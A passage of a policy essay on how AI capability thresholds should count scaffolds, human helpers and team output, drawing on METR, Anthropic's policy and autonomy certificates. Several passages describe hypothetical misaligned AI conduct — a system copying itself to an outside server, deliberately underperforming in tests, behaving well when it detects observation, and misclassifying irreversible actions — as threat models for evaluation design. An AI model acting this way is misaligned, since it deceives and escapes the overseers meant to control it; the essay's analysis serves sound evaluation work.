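METR's central figures may not quite support this. The policy compares current progress with two baselines, the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much and the pace Anthropic would expect, apparently without AI's help. If progress is now 2.0 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, so the current pace is only about 1.7 times the second baseline. Progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old rate to be at least twice both baselines, which is near the top of METR's range. The policy's wording is loose enough that Cotra's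 reading could also be right.

When the estimate is this close to the threshold, the result depends on whether the developer has to show that the model crossed it or that it didn't. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below. OpenAI applied a similar standard to hacking in 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Anthropic's current policy treats the research threshold as met only if Anthropic determines that it has been. METR's finding that a crossing was "plausible" would probably have triggered the old rule, but it doesn't trigger the new one.

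## Which kinds of help should count toward a threshold

In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR's study of Anthropic, which includes the same version of the model, found that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. A threshold for the model alone and a threshold for the company using it could therefore give different answers, so whoever sets a threshold has to decide which help counts. There are at least five options:

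| Rule | What the evaluator counts | Who comes closest to using it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal loop | The model with a command line and little else | CAIS, in its coding comparisons |
| Best current scaffold | The model in the strongest software available today | OpenAI, in its Preparedness Framework |
| Forecast scaffold | Software likely to exist within a stated period, such as a year | Anthropic's 2025 policy, which asked for informal forecasts |
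| Live help | A good scaffold plus a person with an intervention budget | Feng and colleagues, in their assisted evaluations |
| Team output | What people and AI produce together per hour of human labour | METR, in its pilot with a fixed research task |

Anthropic's threshold on the rate of progress is close to the team output rule, but it measures progress per year. If Anthropic doubled its staff, its research could speed up without anyone getting more done per hour.

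### Counting only software

A test in a minimal loop is cheap to run, and anyone with access to the model can repeat it later with the same code. It is also equally fair to all developers, because nobody has tuned the loop to suit one company's model.

But it can badly understate what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives a hacking example in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of memory bug in the original version of a test. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and METR found no such jump when it tried newer models in Claude Code and Codex. But those are general-purpose coding scaffolds, and a serious attacker would write a specialised tool for finding security bugs, like Naptime.

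A developer facing a safety threshold might prefer a low score, and could get one by training a model to depend on the tools in its own product. CAIS's results for the smallest GPT-5.4 model suggest that a minimal loop can hide much of a model's ability even when nobody intends it. Concerns about gaming usually focus on inflated scores. *how to game the metr plot* points out that METR's older suite had only 14 one-to-four-hour tasks, on publicly known topics, so a developer could raise a model's horizon by training on similar problems.

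Testing in the best current scaffold fixes much of the understatement, but nobody can prove that a scaffold is the best. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests aiming for the performance that a motivated bad actor could get out of the model. It says that a score can always be improved, so there is no clear stopping point. Doing more than such an actor would do is the cautious choice, but the paper describes this as probably a poor use of effort.

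This rule also makes scores harder to repeat. If a model scores 40% in January and 48% in June, the whole difference may come from the software. A developer that wants a low score can also put little effort into elicitation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) proposes a partial remedy: document the elicitation and give the report and transcripts of individual runs to independent reviewers. A reviewer who sees the model fail 30 times because of the same broken tool will know that the score is too low.

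Forecasting future scaffolds makes sense when a developer can't take a model back. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can put it in any scaffold invented later. But there doesn't seem to be a good way to make the forecast. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% on this point. The developer's framework mentions a "safety buffer" for later improvements, but according to the review, it needs more detail on which improvements the developer had tried and what forecasts justified the buffer's size.

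The Naptime case shows how hard it is to choose the size of the buffer. An evaluator who saw the 5% score and allowed for a tripling would have predicted 15%, far below the 71% that followed. A buffer large enough to cover that gain, 66 percentage points, would put every model over a 50% threshold, including models that fail every task. In the coding comparisons described earlier, changing the scaffold added at most about 25 points, so a buffer of about 25 points might be reasonable for ordinary software work. Evaluators could at least publish their forecasts and check them a year later to see whether they tend to guess too low.

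### Counting people as well

Feng and colleagues describe an agent that needs only a click of approval to earn money. Almost anybody could supply that click, so the example is a good argument for counting live help.

Testing with people costs more. An assisted evaluation takes five rounds, four of them with a person, to establish that an agent needs a user in control throughout. Feng and colleagues suggest saving money by starting at the level where the evaluator expects the agent to end up. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that a simple test costs about $10,000 per model and that testing experts in fields such as AI research or cybersecurity could cost ten times as much. Four rounds at that higher price would cost about $400,000. A frontier developer can afford this, but finding enough experts who haven't already seen the tasks may be harder.

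The helper's time budget also matters a great deal, because a helper with 16 hours for a 16-hour task can ignore the model and do the work themselves. Even 10 minutes is too long if the helper already knows the answer and can paste it in. A company that wanted a low score could instead hire helpers who know nothing about the subject. An evaluator therefore has to specify who helps, what they may say, and how long they may help.

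Measuring a team's output avoids most of these arguments about who contributed what. If a research group gets three times as much done per hour, it doesn't matter for this purpose whether the good ideas came from a person, a scaffold or the model. In a July note on its research, METR (2026) says the ideal is to compare researchers with and without AI, but that getting an accurate answer this way is very difficult.

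Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that some developers refused to work without AI. They also suspect that cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 changed who took part. A team that repeated the study at the old rate might recruit different people and measure a different speed-up from the same tools.

Asking people takes much less effort, but their answers vary widely. The July note mentions self-reported gains of about 4 times from the Claude Mythos Preview system card and about 2 times from METR's own work, and says both sources recommend a great deal of caution. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR found a median reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. More thorough methods also leave a wide range of estimates. Mowshowitz gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 for METR's finding that Anthropic's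 progress has doubled. A company that has to act at 2 can't determine from an interval that wide whether to act.

The answer also depends on which tasks we count. METR distinguishes between AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of what they produce. Suppose an engineer used to spend 10% of the week making charts, and AI makes charts ten times faster. The engineer's old week of work would now take 91% of a week, a speed-up of 1.1. But because charts are now quick to make, the engineer makes far more of them and spends half the week on them. Without AI, the new week's work would take five weeks for the charts and half a week for everything else, so the speed-up is 5.5. The gain in value is probably somewhere in between, since the extra charts are likely to be worth less than the first few.

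Speed-up estimates from single projects can be even higher. *cyborg evals* mentions Paul Biggar, who has a doctorate in compiler design and built a compiler in one to two weeks with Claude Code. Biggar says it would have taken at least two years without help, which implies a speed-up of at least 50. This is a poor basis for a company-wide threshold because it is one expert's estimate for a project that suited both the expert and the model.

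### Who would be helping

Much of the disagreement about these rules goes away once we specify the danger.

An AI system that acts against the company running it, for example by copying itself to an outside server, has no willing helper, so counting an expert's hints would overstate the danger. It does have the company's own scaffolds and computing power, which may be much better than anything outside. It therefore seems about right to test the model in the best scaffold the company actually uses. The company can repeat the test whenever it adopts a better one, so it has less need for a forecast.

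People might still help such a system without realizing it. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions. An evaluator can easily account for this help by having software approve everything the agent asks for. The system might also do badly on purpose during the test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* proposes training the model further on the tested tasks, on the grounds that a model probably couldn't keep hiding an ability through that training.

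A company that uses AI to speed up its own research has hundreds of skilled people who want the model to succeed, know how it tends to behave and can discard its failures. Any test of the model alone will miss what they add, so the team's output is the natural measure here, even though estimates of it have wide error bars.

A malicious user supplies some steering but may lack expertise. Someone with no training who wants to make a pathogen can type "that didn't work" for months without knowing why. To test for this danger, an evaluator should allow plenty of time and recruit helpers as skilled as the likely attackers. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests finding less skilled helpers by offering so little money that experts aren't interested. A test with novices would understate what state-backed hackers could do. Attackers can also wait for better software, so forecasting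 those improvements matters more here than for a system inside the company.

The success rate that matters also differs. A company can discard nine bad research ideas and keep the tenth, and a malicious user can often try again, but a system whose operators will shut it down after one suspicious act may need to succeed nearly every time. METR (2026) estimates that measuring time horizons at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Its older suite had 14 tasks between one and four hours long, too few to measure this.

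Anthropic already separates the three dangers to some extent by making different commitments for each, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. At its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain protections such as access controls and software that blocks dangerous requests. At the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, it will describe what its models can do and how it monitors them. At the threshold for automated research, it will pursue goals from its published safety plan. Using a different test for each danger would fit this structure well.

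### One model under all five rules

Suppose a company sets a threshold at finishing 50 of 100 tasks that would each take a skilled person 16 hours. Its new model finishes 30 in a minimal loop and 42 in the best scaffold available. The evaluators expect better software to add 4 to 14 tasks within a year.

For live help, a person gets 30 minutes per task and works with the best scaffold. An expert rescues 35% of the tasks that the model would have failed and spoils 5% of those it would have finished:

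$$42 \times 0.95 + 58 \times 0.35 \approx 60$$

A novice rescues only 10% and spoils 8%:

$$42 \times 0.92 + 58 \times 0.10 \approx 44$$

Team output is measured in different units, so it needs its own threshold, say twice what people produce without AI. The expert spends 50 hours helping with the 100 tasks, and people then spend 640 hours doing the 40 failed tasks by hand. In those 690 hours, the team completes work that would take people 1,600 hours without AI. This is a speed-up of 2.3, which is above the threshold.

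| Rule | Result | Threshold | Over the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal loop | 30 tasks | 50 tasks | No |
| Best current scaffold | 42 tasks | 50 tasks | No |
| Forecast scaffold, within a year | 46–56 tasks | 50 tasks | Unclear |
| Live help from a novice | 44 tasks | 50 tasks | No |
| Live help from an expert | 60 tasks | 50 tasks | Yes |
| Team output with an expert | 2.3 times | 2 times | Yes |

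If the company used only its best-scaffold result, it would report a model below the threshold while its own researchers were getting more than twice as much done on these tasks. Using only the expert's result would overstate what the model could do against the company, because no expert would be helping it. The novice's result is the relevant one for an unskilled attacker, but it is little guide to what a state-backed group could do.

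Some of these results are also less certain than they appear in the table. With 100 tasks, a score of 42 has a 95% interval of roughly 32 to 52, so the model may be above the threshold in today's best scaffold. The team's speed-up depends heavily on what the company counts. If someone needs two hours to check each of the 100 results, the speed-up falls from 2.3 to 1.8, which is below the threshold. If the company counts only the 60 successes and the expert's 50 hours, it rises to 19. If tasks like these make up half of the researchers' work and the rest goes no faster, their overall speed-up is 1.4.

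### Reporting the help

A developer doesn't have to choose a single rule if it reports enough detail for others to apply their own. It can, for example, plot success against the intervention budget, as Kolluri and colleagues do with TCR@k. They also show why every score should be reported with its budget. Earlier agent-security researchers tested their own designs with no interventions but compared them with undefended systems that in effect had unlimited approvals. This difference in help was part of why the secure designs looked less useful than they were.

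For approvals, an evaluator can draw the whole curve from one set of runs by counting how many approvals each success needed. This works less well for advice, because people who know they have only two interventions will probably save them for serious problems, while people with 20 will use some on minor ones. To measure success with two pieces of advice, an evaluator needs a separate test with that limit.

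The time people spend helping an AI system is easy to total, at least when the help comes in separate pieces. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) tested software that checks an AI research assistant's work and refers uncertain cases to a person. Over 828 examples, the software made 45 to 94 referrals, depending on the model. One or two concerned research plans, and about 30 to 70 concerned references. Reviewers took about 53 seconds for a reference and 57 seconds for a full report, so they spent roughly 40 to 90 minutes in total.

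The same paper reports that the person disagreed with the software in only one or two cases per run. Nearly all of the interventions therefore changed nothing, which neither the count nor the minutes would show. Fewer referrals aren't always better, either. GPT-4o made fewer than o4-mini, and the paper considers overconfidence a possible reason. For longer work, where people switch between tasks, METR suggests measuring human time from screen recordings or code editor logs.

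*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) offers several more measures for agents that share a web browser with a person. Suppose a run has 100 actions, and the person takes over for actions 41 to 45 and again for actions 96 to 100:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency: takeovers per action | 2 / 100 | 2% |
| Intensity: the person's actions relative to the agent's | 10 / 90 | 11% |
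| Average position of the person's actions in the run | (43 + 98) / 2, out of 100 | 71% of the way through |
| Handback rate: takeovers after which the agent continued | 1 / 2 | 50% |

The handback rate is probably the most informative of these measures. In this example, the agent carried on after the first takeover, but the person finished the job during the second. If both takeovers had come earlier and the agent had finished the job alone, only the handback rate and the average position would be different.

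*HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, reports a rescue rate, which is the share of tasks the agent failed alone that succeed once a person takes part. It also scores whether the agent uses the feedback. A rescue rate can overstate the person's contribution, because some failed tasks would have succeeded on a second attempt without help. The evaluator should also rerun the failed tasks without the person and subtract any successes. It also helps to report separately the tasks that the agent completed alone but failed with a person involved. In the hypothetical example, the expert's net gain of 18 tasks came from rescuing about 20 and spoiling about 2.

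What the person contributed is harder to summarise, but broad categories are useful. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people who had worked with AI agents to recall the most serious difficulty in each task. Of 588 such tasks, the agent recovered by itself in 23.0%, and human intervention moved the work forward in 76.0%. The commonest kinds of help were these:

| What the person did | Share of tasks |
| --- | --- |
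| Added context or clarified the requirements | 35.2% |
| Diagnosed the problem or changed the method | 34.7% |
| Edited part of the work | 3.2% |
| Took over | 0.7% |

As the paper emphasises, people mostly changed what the agent knew and rarely did the work themselves. But the two largest categories of help, adding context and diagnosing problems, have very different implications for a threshold. Adding context often means telling the agent which customer or file the request was about, which any user can do. Diagnosing a problem may require more expertise than the rest of the task, and an unskilled attacker couldn't do it. The data are also people's recollections of the worst moment in each task, so they are weak evidence about routine help.

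### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would officially record some of this information. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is the evidence for the agent's level of autonomy. An outside body, such as a government institute or METR, would run its own private tests and then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. Someone building a team of agents could then avoid choosing only agents that wait for an operator to assign them tasks.

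Renewals could be a serious burden. A certificate covers one set of technical specifications in one environment, and a new tool can invalidate it. A company that offers 5 models with 10 sets of tools in 4 environments needs 200 certificates, and it may update some of those products every week. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster procedure for minor updates, but somebody has to decide which updates are minor.

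Reading the code might be an easier way to screen updates. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes inspecting the software that runs an agent, without running the agent, and scoring it for its possible impact and the oversight it allows. This could quickly reveal that an update had removed an approval step. Feng and colleagues object that code inspection misses how the user and the agent interact, and they are probably right that it couldn't replace live tests.

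Anthropic's usage study describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and concludes that tests before release can't fully capture it. A certificate that correctly states that an agent is designed to seek approval will still mislead readers about how much oversight the agent gets if its users approve everything without reading.

Certificates would also do little about the three dangers. A malicious user with API access to the model can write a new scaffold with no approval step. A research company cares about how fast its teams work, regardless of its agents' certified level. For a system acting against its operators, the certificate would confirm that the agent paused for approval during the tests, when it may have detected that it was being observed. Certificates seem more useful for ordinary products, where a buyer wants to know how often an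 agent will pause for approval before acting.

### Whether to require particular forms of oversight

Anthropic argues in the same study that it is "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns". Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often, so a law that required approval of every action would force them back to a method they had abandoned. Anthropic thinks such a requirement would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer rules that focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and step in effectively.

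The evidence that people stop reading approvals supports Anthropic's narrow point. But Anthropic sells these agents and has an interest in light rules, and its evidence comes mostly from programming. The study notes that people can test and compare software before releasing it, and that the same shift may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Experienced programmers' preference for monitoring also doesn't show that they catch the errors that matter.

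A narrower mandate that required approval only for irreversible actions might avoid most of the friction. In a sample of nearly a million actions through Anthropic's API, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example), so such a rule would interrupt the agent about once in every 125 actions. But these actions are hard to identify. Claude classified the actions in the sample, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably know which of its actions are consequential. An agent acting against its operators would also have a reason to misclassify them.

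Regulators could also set requirements for the controls and let users decide how to use them. Herrmann wants the interface to show everyone affected by an intervention how the person and the system share control before, during and after it. A regulator could test such an interface by planting errors and measuring how many people notice and stop them in time. This would make Anthropic's "position to intervene" a requirement that products could pass or fail.

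Anthropic's objection applies much less to rules about reporting. A company can log approvals, corrections and the minutes people spend without telling anyone how to work. Keeping this log would be hard for the model supplier, because Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. Companies that build products on the API can link them, so a reporting rule would have to apply to those companies too.
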